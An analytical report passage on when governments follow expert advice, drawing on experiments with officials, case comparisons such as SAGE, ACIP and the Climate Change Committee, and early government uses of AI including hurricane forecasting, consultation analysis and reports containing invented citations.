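Counting adopted nudges probably misses some of the trials' influence. One department stopped sending the text reminders for court hearings that it had tested, but began sending similar texts about citations. Cities reported that 22 per cent of the trials were followed by a similar use elsewhere or inspired a new trial. Trials of existing messages were no more likely to spread in these ways, as one would expect if the idea had moved to a different procedure.

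### Mayors in Brazil

The best evidence that information can change policy comes from an experiment at a convention for newly elected mayors in Brasília in late 2016. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained what the letters should say (the deadline, the risk of fines or audits, and that most people pay on time) and how much such letters had raised payments in earlier trials. The mayors took home a short printed summary.

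Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81 per cent of them. About 32 per cent of municipalities in the uninvited group sent reminders of some kind. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

That figure applies to the mayors who attended, and only 38 per cent of those invited did. An invitation therefore raised the chance of adoption by about 4 percentage points, or one extra municipality for every 25 invitations. The data are compatible with an effect of attendance anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Adoption was self-reported, but reports from tax officials, who had not attended and had less reason to please the researchers, gave almost the same result as the mayors' reports.

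It's also unclear what persuaded the mayors. In one session, an organisation they trusted told them that the letters existed, how to write them and how well they worked. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have done as well. The session did give mayors and their tax officials more accurate beliefs about what the letters achieve, which suggests that the evidence played some part. A third group that received only the recommendation would have shown whether the evidence mattered.

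The policy was easy to adopt because reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and Brazilian mayors have a great deal of personal authority over local taxes. Hjort and colleagues chose it partly for these reasons, and they warn that changing officials' beliefs may not lead as readily to expensive or contentious policies.

DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data to see whether existing procedures mattered there too. In their preferred model, among mayors whose municipalities already sent a letter, the session persuaded about 42 per cent to adopt the recommended wording. Among the other mayors, it persuaded about 3 per cent to adopt either the letter or the wording. But the 42 per cent figure is very uncertain, and a different model, in which some mayors adopted the letter and the wording together, fits the data about as well. The researchers in Brazil had not asked what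 each municipality was sending before the convention.

### How officials read results

Evidence has to change what officials believe before they can act on it. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to predict how a programme for young children would affect test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their predictions a good part of the way towards the result, but about a quarter did not change theirs at all. The officials were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth perhaps $36 to see a study.

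Officials gave too little weight to how reliable each study was. One American study was about 38 times larger than another. Under a simple model of rational learning, officials should have given the larger study about 38 times as much weight, relative to what they already believed, but they gave it about five times as much.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness among 400 people at or connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an invented programme, saw invented results, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant had expected.

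Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and gave too little weight to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a rational person with the same starting beliefs would, and to be too confident in it. Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, although they knew less about the programmes. But they were no more biased in how they learned. Participants did better when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent margin of error.

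The two studies conflict on whether officials favour good news. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the Brazilian officials did. Vivalt and Coville's design is better suited to the question because they set the good and bad news themselves. In Brazil, the larger studies happened to report smaller effects, which makes it hard to tell a preference for good news from respect for large samples. The Brazilian officials, however, saw real results. Selective adherence may be weaker for test scores than for lockdowns, on which officials have taken public positions.

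Disappointing results may also affect whether officials want more evidence. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes a large trial that found a widely used programme to be ineffective. Policymakers had overestimated the programme's effect and lowered their estimates when they saw the result, but afterwards they wanted fewer experiments. An agency that reacted this way would update its beliefs correctly after each experiment but gradually stop learning, because it would run fewer of them.

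### Choices on paper

Researchers can vary many features of a programme at once if the programme is invented. In November 2025 Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed pairs of invented programmes on housing, crime or staff wellbeing to 1,713 American local officials. Each programme came with up to 15 randomly assigned facts, and the officials said which programme they would recommend.

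| Comparison | Rise in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect against no effect | 28 |
| Favourable against unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low against high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes against needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Study of 5,000 people against study of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised trial against focus group | 2.2 (could be chance) |

Officials preferred effective programmes but gave little weight to the quality of the evidence. They even rated studies that reported large effects as more rigorous, although the researchers had assigned the effects at random. Support was also more than 10 points higher when a large effect was expressed as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. A fall in evictions from 6 to 4.5 per cent, for example, gets more support when described as a 25 per cent cut than as a cut of 1.5 percentage points. An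 adviser who reports a modest effect from a careful study is therefore at a disadvantage against one who reports a large effect from a poor study.

The sample is a serious limitation. Spohn and colleagues emailed more than 227,000 officials and fewer than 1 per cent answered. Of the respondents, 72 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 2.5 per cent held elected office.

Officials also give weight to who recommends a programme. Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked government and development bank staff to choose between hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment. Policymakers would accept an effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 5.8 points smaller if the evaluation came from their own country rather than another region. The typical cash-transfer programme raises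 enrolment by about 5 points, so policymakers valued an expert's recommendation about as much as such a programme's entire effect.

Participants knew only that the expert was local. Trusting such a person may be sensible, since an evaluation from another continent can't show whether a ministry's schools have room. The size of the preference for local experts is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Vivalt and colleagues estimated it at 5.4 points, with a margin of error for policymakers from about zero to 11. That draft covers 172 people, only about half of them from governments.

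*Improving Officials’ Use of Evidence* (2026) comes closer to real decisions because its experiment took place while Colombian municipal officials were drawing up their policies in the national planning cycle. Officials who received information about programmes to reduce violence against women expected the programmes to work better, by 3.7 percentage points, and said they were more willing to carry them out, by 0.15 on a four-point scale. Both effects were larger when the evidence was strong and when the information included practical guidance on running the programme. The rise in willingness is small and reflects stated intentions.

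### Preference and practice

In the survey, fitting a city's existing processes raised a programme's chances of being recommended by 5 points. In the American trials, the corresponding advantage was 55 points. The comparison is rough, because Spohn and colleagues described existing processes in a sentence, while the cities in the trials either had a letter or did not. But the difference is too large to be explained by definitions. Recommending a programme in a survey takes one click, even if a city would have to hire staff to run it, so a survey leaves out most of what stops officials from acting. The forecasters also overlooked much of this.

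The experiments agree more on which features of evidence matter to officials. Officials respond to large effects but neglect how reliable the results are, and they welcome help with putting a policy into practice. In the city trials, adoption also rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent for the smallest third of effects to 38 per cent for the largest third, though that rise could be due to chance.

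The results from Brazil and the American cities are compatible. In Brazil, a short session changed policy in some municipalities because the new policy was cheap and the mayor could order it, but only about one in 25 invitations led to a change. The American cities did not adopt the nudges from 23 of the 33 trials that had found a clear improvement. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that cities obtained about a third of the gains they could have had by adopting every nudge with a positive result.

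Evidence may affect larger policies even less. Rao's *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (2024) matched 128 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean to later government spending on those programmes, and found "a precise zero relationship" between results and spending. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, since governments had collaborated on more than half of the evaluations and more than half of the finance ministers had doctorates, mostly in economics, according to VoxDev's *The evidence gap on evidence use* (2026). Rao's explanation is that withdrawing payments from families is unpopular and increasing them is politically hard. Governments did not receive these results at random, so the study could have missed a real effect if, for example, governments raised spending on struggling programmes to fix them.

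Rao found that results did predict spending in one case, when researchers finished quickly and the party in office during the evaluation was still in power when the findings came out. Such a government could take credit for what had worked. It may also have cared more about the answer and hurried the researchers along.

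## Features that went with uptake across the cases

Experiments can isolate the effect of one fact about a programme, but most experiments on officials have dealt with small decisions, such as the wording of a letter. The larger cases each happened once, with many features mixed together, so comparing them cannot prove why a government followed its advisers. The comparison can still show which features usually came with uptake, and it provides evidence against some popular explanations.

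### Twelve cases and eight features

In the first six rows of the table, governments took up most of the advice. In the other six, they took up less of it or took much longer to do so. The Climate Change Committee has two rows because ministers treated its carbon budgets and its annual recommendations so differently.

"One addressee" means that a single person or authority could act without anyone else's consent. A "duty to answer" is a legal duty to reply to the advice, and "part" in that column means a weaker duty, such as a deadline for deciding. Advice was "affordable" if the people who had to act could do so at modest cost, and had "help" if those people supported the change. It was "repeated" if the same advisers had already given much the same advice. Harm was "visible" if the public could see it when the decision fell due. In the totals, a "yes" counts as 1 and a "part" as a half,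 so the maximum is 6.

| Case | Uptake | Specific decision | One addressee | Duty to answer | Affordable | Help | Fits existing policy | Repeated | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC deadlines, 1990–92 | High | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March 2020 restrictions | High | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | Part | No | Yes |
| FDA votes | 78–86% | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part |
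| ACIP before June 2025 | Nearly all | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
| ACIP after June 2025 | All three main votes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Carbon budgets | Always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | No | Part |
| Methyl bromide, American growers | Slow | Yes | No | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Pandemic planning, 2016–20 | 8 of 22 lessons | Part | No | No | Part | Part | Yes | Part | No |
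| September 2020 measures | 1 of 5 at the time | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | No | No | Part |
| Warnings before 2008 | Almost none | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes | No |
| ESRB housing advice, 2019 | 12 of 17, but 3 of 8 limits on borrowers | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No |
| Climate Change Committee's annual advice | 23% | Part | No | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part |
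| **Total, first six cases** | | 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **Total, other six cases** | | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |

The gap between the totals is widest for a single addressee (3.5 points), followed by fit with existing policy (2.5), affordability, help and visible harm (2 each), and a specific decision (1.5). There was almost no gap for a duty to answer. Repetition was more common where uptake was low.

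This ranking is fragile. The codes are judgements made after the outcomes were known, and nobody has coded the cases independently. The selection also leans towards famous successes and failures, and leaves out the many committees whose advice ministers partly followed without much notice. If the codes were unrelated to uptake, randomly splitting the twelve cases into two groups of six would still produce a gap of 3.5 points for a single addressee about 4 per cent of the time. With eight features, the chance that at least one would produce a result that strong is perhaps one in four. The ESRB housing advice could go in either half. Moving it to the upper half leaves a single addressee first and fit with existing policy second, but makes the result for a duty to answer slightly positive.

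### How the features worked

A single addressee probably matters because each additional party that has to agree can refuse. The FDA and the CDC's director could act alone. A reply to the Climate Change Committee needed the agreement of other departments. According to an interviewee in Dudley's thesis, internal clearance took up so much of the three months allowed that policy teams often had only three or four weeks to respond. An official described the resulting refusals and vague answers as a "negotiated middle ground". The CFC deadlines are an exception, since dozens of governments had to decide together. But the Montreal Protocol let a two-thirds majority bind the rest, so one reluctant government could not block a faster phase-out.

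Governments take up advice more often when it fits existing policy, partly because they already planned to do what it recommends, so the advice has less influence. One official told Dudley that the government's replies reflected what ministers had already decided, and that the committee's reports did not prompt policies nobody was considering. The same may be true of ACIP after June 2025, when it endorsed positions the health secretary already held. In pandemic planning, the lessons of Exercise Cygnus fit the existing influenza strategy, but officials still left most of them undone.

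Affordability and help usually go together, because people resist changes that cost them money. In 2019 and 2020 the Climate Change Committee recommended an earlier end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars, and the government agreed. An interviewee from the committee thought the government would have refused if the car industry had been hostile. After the floods of 2007, a government review recommended requiring developers to install systems in new housing that let rainwater drain away slowly. Parliament passed the law in 2010, but ministers did not bring it into force in England, though the committee asked them to in 2014, 2019 and 2020. An interviewee blamed lobbying by housing developers over the cost. The advice failed even though it was specific and repeated, it followed a visible disaster, and Parliament had already passed the law.

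Governments more often followed expert advice after visible harm when they had to decide while people were still alarmed, as with CFCs and the restrictions of March 2020. Attention can have the same effect without any harm. The Climate Change Committee had long wanted the carbon budgets to cover international flights and shipping, and the government accepted this when it was about to host a United Nations climate conference. A committee interviewee said that ministers did not want to be seen rejecting the advice then.

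The result for specific decisions seems to conflict with the regressions on climate advice, in which recommendations with targets or deadlines had lower uptake. The reason may be who sets the question. An FDA committee gives a precise answer to a question that the agency has to settle anyway, while ministers who accept a climate recommendation with a deadline limit their own later choices. Most of the gap in the table also comes from one case, the vague warnings before 2008.

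The government must respond to both the carbon budgets and the annual climate advice, but ministers always accept the budgets and mostly do not accept the annual advice. Interviewees felt that advice on adaptation suffered because the law sets no targets for it, and one said that some officials saw the committee as "just another body with an opinion". In its replies, however, the government accepted a slightly larger share of the recommendations on adaptation than of those on cutting emissions. There are reasons besides uptake to want a duty to respond. Pielke argues in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* that the public deserves to know what advice leaders received and why they did or didn't follow it.

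The low uptake of repeated recommendations is misleading because advisers repeat what governments have refused. Dudley calls repetition a symptom of advice going unused. The FDA's advisers seldom need to vote twice. Only the adaptation results suggest that repeating a refused recommendation helps.

### The same advisers, different answers

SAGE's September advice for a circuit breaker had most of what people tell advisers to provide. It named the measure, explained why it was urgent, and was more specific than the March advice. SAGE also had only one prime minister to persuade, and his government had acted on the March advice within hours. But the September advice fit existing policy less well, because ministers had only just introduced the rule of six, and the harm was less visible, because most of the coming deaths were still a projection.

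The table also omits rival advice, which mattered in September, when it came from the Treasury and from scientists who opposed a circuit breaker. Rajan's warning met similar opposition from Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve, and the Treasury also blocked much of the climate advice. Opposition from a rival with standing inside the government may be one of the best predictors of refusal, but this idea came from these cases, so they cannot also be used to test it.

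Methyl bromide and CFCs came under the same treaty, with the same kind of panels and the same voting rules. But American growers resisted giving up methyl bromide, and its producers had no substitute to sell, so well-designed panels were not enough on their own. The case fits the columns for affordability and help fairly well.

The third pair concerns carbon budgets. In *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, Averchenkova et al. (2018) already warned that a gap had opened between Britain's climate targets and the policies to meet them. They thought ministers who did not follow the committee's policy advice more carefully risked a judicial review, in which a court examines whether the government acted lawfully. Groups have since won such cases, though ministers still decide on each recommendation based on its own costs.

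The ACIP case is the reverse of these pairs. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced every member, yet the CDC kept adopting the committee's votes. Officials could change the vaccine schedule without doctors' consent, so the decision did not depend on help from those who had to change. That help mattered afterwards, when medical societies and some states kept using other schedules.

### Were credible, relevant and fair panels followed?

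The four comparisons are a fair test of the claim that advice needs credibility, relevance and fairness. Uptake varied widely even where the advisers and their procedures stayed much the same. After the change at ACIP, uptake stayed high although the procedures for choosing members collapsed. So the experts' standing cannot be the main difference between the cases at the top of the table and those at the bottom.

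A weaker form of the claim holds. The thresholds that Cash and colleagues proposed are only minimums, so advice that meets them can still fail. The circuit breaker and the climate recommendations are consistent with this, and Rajan's warning supports it, since colleagues at the IMF did not find his scenario credible.

ACIP is harder to fit into this pattern. By the time the new committee voted on Covid-19 vaccines in September 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics had sued the government and published its own schedule, so distrust was evident before the decision. The CDC adopted the vote anyway. Cash and colleagues do say that information has to satisfy several audiences at once, and the new committee plainly failed to satisfy paediatricians and many states. On that reading, their three attributes are more help in predicting whether advice is accepted across a whole country than whether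 the official at the top accepts it.

Interviews with officials support the same conclusion. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than 70 interviews with people who make urban water policy. They cared most about whether research was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible, and much less about its credibility and legitimacy. But officials may leave credibility unmentioned because they take it for granted in the scientists they already consult, and a study of one sector is limited evidence about cabinets.

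The research on environmental decisions, which found that consultation predicted impact better than credibility did, challenges Cash and colleagues' claim less than it seems to. It covered only 15 decisions, and, by the University of Vermont's account, consultation worked partly by making policymakers see the research as unbiased and representative of many views, which is close to what Cash and colleagues mean by legitimacy. Cash and Belloy (2020) revisit the claim in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* and conclude that it still looks useful, though they call their explorations tentative.

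### What reviews of evidence use have found

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps or hinders the use of evidence in policy, most of them on health, and counts how many mentioned each factor.

| Most common barriers | Studies | Most common aids | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor access to research | 63 | Good access to research | 65 |
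| Unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings | 54 | Collaboration | 49 |
| Bad timing or no opportunity | 42 | Clear, relevant and reliable findings | 46 |
| Policymakers' lack of research skills | 26 | Relationships with policymakers | 39 |
| Costs | 25 | Relationships with researchers or information staff | 37 |

Legal or legislative support comes up rarely, five times as a barrier and three times as an aid. This is consistent with the weak result for a duty to answer, but it may only mean that few researchers asked about the law.

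These are unweighted counts of mentions, so a factor at the top may have a small effect. Most of the studies reported what people thought or remembered. Only 14 used documents and 11 used observation to establish what had happened. The participants were often researchers, who have a reason to blame poor access to research. Oliver and colleagues were struck by how similar the answers were across very different countries and policy areas, and suspected that similar methods were the cause. *New directions in evidence-based policy research*, a later critique, also asks whether the familiar barriers are real or artefacts of how researchers study the subject.

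The literature is now much larger. *What factors influence evidence use in policy?* (2026) maps 2,199 studies from 2012 to 2022. The studies most often reported the relevance of the evidence as a factor, followed by organisational factors such as money, staff, skills and managers' support. They include 379 evaluations of attempts to increase the use of evidence, but few evaluations of any kind compare officials who received help with similar officials who did not. *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 that do, found in a search up to January 2023. Training showed promise for improving officials' skills. Better access to evidence had small positive effects, and research briefs alone rarely changed what officials believed.

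So the factor people mention most has only a modest effect when researchers test it. One reason may be that access was seldom the difficulty in these cases, because the advisers already had the government's attention. Ministers had the SAGE minutes when they refused the circuit breaker. The reviews mostly concern research that officials may never see, while formal advice reaches officials but then runs into cost, other departments and people with something to lose. Reviews mention those obstacles too. Suazo-Galdames, Saracostti and Chaple-Gil name political resistance and institutional barriers alongside limited contact between scientists and policymakers, and 26 of the studies in the 2014 review mentioned other pressures on policy.

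Personal contact, the most popular remedy, has drawbacks that the lists omit. The 2014 review updated a 2002 review of 24 interview studies. According to the summary in *Individual and institutional capacity-building for evidence-informed health policy-making in Iran*, the earlier reviewers warned that personal contact might also encourage officials to use research selectively. The climate advisers' experience suggests another problem. Meeting officials before publishing each report helped some recommendations find a senior supporter, but the advisers also used the meetings to learn what the government might accept, and considered rewording recommendations to meet objections. Such contact can raise an acceptance rate while reducing what the advisers ask for, as Caygill warned about parliamentary committees.

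### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Three figures in the record that look like base rates for expert advice measure different things. They are 23 per cent for the Climate Change Committee, 13 of 18 (72 per cent) in the ESRB's own summary of its housing advice, and 78 per cent for the FDA's committees.

| Figure | What the advisers proposed | What counted as uptake | Who chose the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
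| 23% of 592 | Policies, often new and across several departments | A written reply that one researcher classed as full or partial agreement | The committee |
| 13 of 18 | Measures against housing risks in six countries | Some action by the authority, including action already planned | The board, which includes governors of the national central banks |
| 78% of 376 | A verdict on one product | A decision that matched the vote | The FDA, which also made the decision |

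Changing the counting rule can change the figures considerably. Counting everything short of a rejection raises the rate for the climate recommendations from 23 to 53 per cent. Counting the two refusals that the assessors accepted would raise the ESRB's figure from 72 to 83 per cent. The FDA's figure needs a different correction, because its decisions would often match the votes by chance.

Selection also contributes to the difference in rates. The FDA can avoid asking for unwelcome advice, whereas the Climate Change Committee has to report every year, whether or not the government is receptive. The committee also repeats recommendations that the government has refused, and each repeat can count as another failure.

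The three rates average 58 per cent, or 45 per cent when weighted by the number of recommendations or votes, but neither figure describes any of the three bodies. The weighted average is lower mainly because the Climate Change Committee made so many recommendations. If it had combined them into half as many, the weighted average would have been higher even if ministers had acted in the same way.

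Sorting the uptake rates by subject doesn't make them reliable. Pielke judged in 2023 that science advice generally works well on topics such as vaccine approval and climate change. That is true of the carbon budgets but badly wrong about the annual climate recommendations. The old system for deciding who should get vaccines lasted only two more years.

Sorting the cases by what the advice demands is more useful. Where one authority could act alone and cheaply, or could leave the cost to its successors, officials followed between 78 per cent and nearly all of the advice. Where acting needed new money, other people's consent or losses that voters would notice at once, the rates were one in five for the September 2020 measures, 23 per cent for the annual climate advice, 36 per cent for the lessons of Exercise Cygnus and 38 per cent for limits on borrowers. Almost no cases fall between the two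 groups, probably because there are so few cases. Even within the right group, the rate indicates only how often officials agreed with the advice. They accepted some of the advice in the high-uptake group because they had already chosen the policy or the advisers.

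## AI-generated analysis in government so far

Governments have only a few years' experience with AI-generated analysis, mostly from separate uses rather than a long series of recommendations that could be counted. Officials have used AI systems to forecast storms, sort letters from the public and draft rules. In December 2026, two companies announced that AI had found weaknesses in encryption. Most of these uses needed one office's consent and little money, conditions associated with high uptake in the older cases.

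### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's path and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead. Traditional computer models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. AI models learn from decades of weather records how conditions tend to develop, and run much faster. The centre began using them in operations in late June 2025, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, eNCA, 2026). In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts into one.

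The National Hurricane Center and its partners tested the AI models before forecasters used them to make decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters then treated the AI models as one more source of guidance alongside the older models.

The centre's advice is easier to test than most advisers' because every hurricane forecast gives a place and a time, whereas the economists who warned of trouble before 2008 rarely gave a date. The centre made 240 forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 and 298 in the eastern Pacific. It measures each forecast's error, which is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. It also measures the forecast's skill, which is the percentage by which that error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour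 of past storms. If the baseline's error is 200 nautical miles and the forecast's is 60, the forecast's skill is 100 × (200 − 60) / 200, or 70 per cent.

The table compares DeepMind's model with the centre's official forecast, which people write. The 2025 results are the centre's own scores, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 results come from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), in which the meteorologist Michael Lowry used figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre.

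| Season and area | Path | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better up to three days ahead | About equal, with the official forecast ahead at 12 and 96 hours |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better from two to five days ahead | Official forecast among the best at every range |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | DeepMind better, by as much as 30 per cent at five days | About equal |

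These comparisons don't show how much AI improved the official forecast, because forecasters had usually seen the model's output before they wrote their own forecasts. The centre's path forecasts for the eastern Pacific broke accuracy records in 2025, but the baseline's errors were also smaller than usual, so the storms were probably easier to predict.

Forecasters give two main reasons why the centre doesn't simply publish the model's forecast, even if the model is better at predicting paths. Brown said that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that a specialist also uses live aircraft and satellite data to judge the storm's current structure. Lowry said that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because a state deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs a forecast that doesn't jump about every six hours. His example is Hurricane Lowell,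 which brushed Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's average error was much smaller than the official forecast's, but its predicted track swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

These are good reasons, though they come from people whose jobs are in question. When the Weather Service's interviewer asked if AI would replace human forecasters, Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science officer, answered "a resounding 'no'" and said that the official forecast beats any individual model. That fits the centre's combined scores for 2023 to 2025, which leave out DeepMind's model, but not the path scores for 2025. The scores also don't measure the value of consistency to the people who order evacuations, so they can't show whether the trade is worth 30 per cent.

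In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), an NPR report, says that conventional models had first forecast that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model had predicted the right stretch of coast from the start. One storm proves little, but the model has also done well on average. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

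### Summaries of public consultations

The British government runs about 500 public consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million analysing the replies, or about £40,000 per consultation. *Consult*, an official record from the science department (DSIT), describes a tool that the department's Incubator for AI built to find common themes in the replies and display them on a dashboard for policy officials.

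Consult had its first live test in a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It sorted more than 2,000 responses to six questions into themes, which Scottish officials refined. Officials also read the responses and agreed with the tool's choices in most cases, and the differences barely changed the ranking of themes, according to UKAuthority. The archived project page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, gives an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. The score combines the share of the tool's labels that matched the human ones with the share of the human labels that the tool found. Two human coders would also disagree about some responses, so the score means little without a figure for how often they do.

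A much larger test followed in 2025, when an independent commission on the water industry received more than 50,000 responses. Horton (2025) reported that Consult grouped them in about two hours for £240 and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reviewers left the tool's suggested themes unchanged for 64 to 69 per cent of responses. For 83 per cent, at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as the tool.

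The evaluators concluded that Consult was as good as human reviewers. That is probably fair for sorting common themes, but both figures are generous. Reviewers who start from the tool's answer may leave a doubtful label alone, and agreement with "at least one" reviewer is easier to reach than agreement with any particular one. The experts' 22 hours of checking comes to about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so they must have looked at only a sample or at the themes as a whole. An average over thousands of responses can also hide the tool's failure to pick out one unusual objection, such as an engineer pointing out a fault in the proposal, that a careful reader would have passed to a minister.

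The commission's work informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but Consult did not necessarily influence that decision. If the tool finds the same themes as human readers, it saves money without changing the advice. The saving has created demand. In July 2026 the government opened a waiting list because it could not supply every team that asked, and it plans a full rollout in 2027, according to its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a second, similar tool.

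### Drafting regulations

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office first associated with Elon Musk, had an AI tool meant to help remove half of all U.S. federal regulations. The housing department had used it to reach decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread some of the law.

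The Department of Transportation went further and planned to write regulations with AI, ProPublica reported in early 2026, citing internal records and interviews with six employees. Lawyers had already shown staff the tools, which use Google's Gemini model. According to notes of a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that President Trump was "very excited" about the plan and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect.

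Drafting of this kind is closer to clerical work than to advice, because the department chooses the rule it wants and then asks for the text. The AI system therefore probably has little influence on the policy but a large effect on how many rules the department can propose. An American agency must still publish most proposals, consider the public's comments and give reasons that a court will accept, and faster drafting helps much less with these steps.

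A case about teenage pregnancy grants shows how the last of those requirements can cause trouble for an agency. In June 2026 the health department, HHS, told grant applicants to teach "body literacy", which it described as understanding how a healthy body works. The notices gave seven references in support. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an article on a small news site that quotes the court papers, a lawyer for the plaintiffs checked all seven. Two appeared not to exist. Three had real authors but named journals that had never published them, and the nearest real articles did not support the claims. One dealt with sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, though HHS had cited it on teenagers' decisions.

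The plaintiffs' lawyer had an interest in finding faults, but the judge, Christopher Cooper, accepted the point. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was inferring this from the kind of error, since nobody had shown the court who or what wrote the notices. His *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) then temporarily barred the department from carrying out the policy, to the extent set out in his opinion.

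Cooper was concerned about more than the invented references. Congress had reserved three quarters of the money for programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", but HHS admitted in its notice that standards for teaching body literacy hardly existed. Cooper wrote that HHS could hold its own views on teenage pregnancy but could not impose conditions that Congress had not intended or that the department had not reasonably explained.

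### Invented references in two official reports

HHS had a similar problem the year before. In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, which cited more than 500 studies. *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) found that seven of them did not exist. One researcher listed as an author confirmed that she had studied anxiety in children but had not written the paper, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*. Other newspapers found two more invented papers and 21 dead links.

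Some references also contained a tag that ChatGPT can leave in text when it cites a source. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported that officials removed the tags and stopped recording their corrections as the errors mounted. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the problems "formatting issues" and would not comment on whether the commission had used AI.

Within hours the White House had replaced all seven references, five with completely different ones and two with real studies by the same authors. The claims could still have been correct, but an author who had drawn them from a particular study would normally have been able to produce it. Georges Benjamin, who headed the American Public Health Association, said the report should be "junked", CIDRAP reported. The commission instead published a strategy in September 2025.

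The Australian case is better documented because the government released its letters. In December 2024 the employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that penalises benefit claimants who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its 237-page report in July 2025 and the department published it. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, on a subject outside her field. "I'd never heard of the book and it sounded preposterous," he said in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

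On 22 August a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the errors, and a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. The department's *Documents released under FOI* show that Deloitte told the finance department in September that it had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw complained that nobody had told her department this. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment, A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$439,000.

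Deloitte's corrected version, which appeared in October, removed the invented references and an invented quotation from a judge. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. NDTV reported that Rudge was struck by how often the new version replaced one false reference with five or more real ones. As in the American report, the conclusions seem to have been reached independently of the references cited for them.

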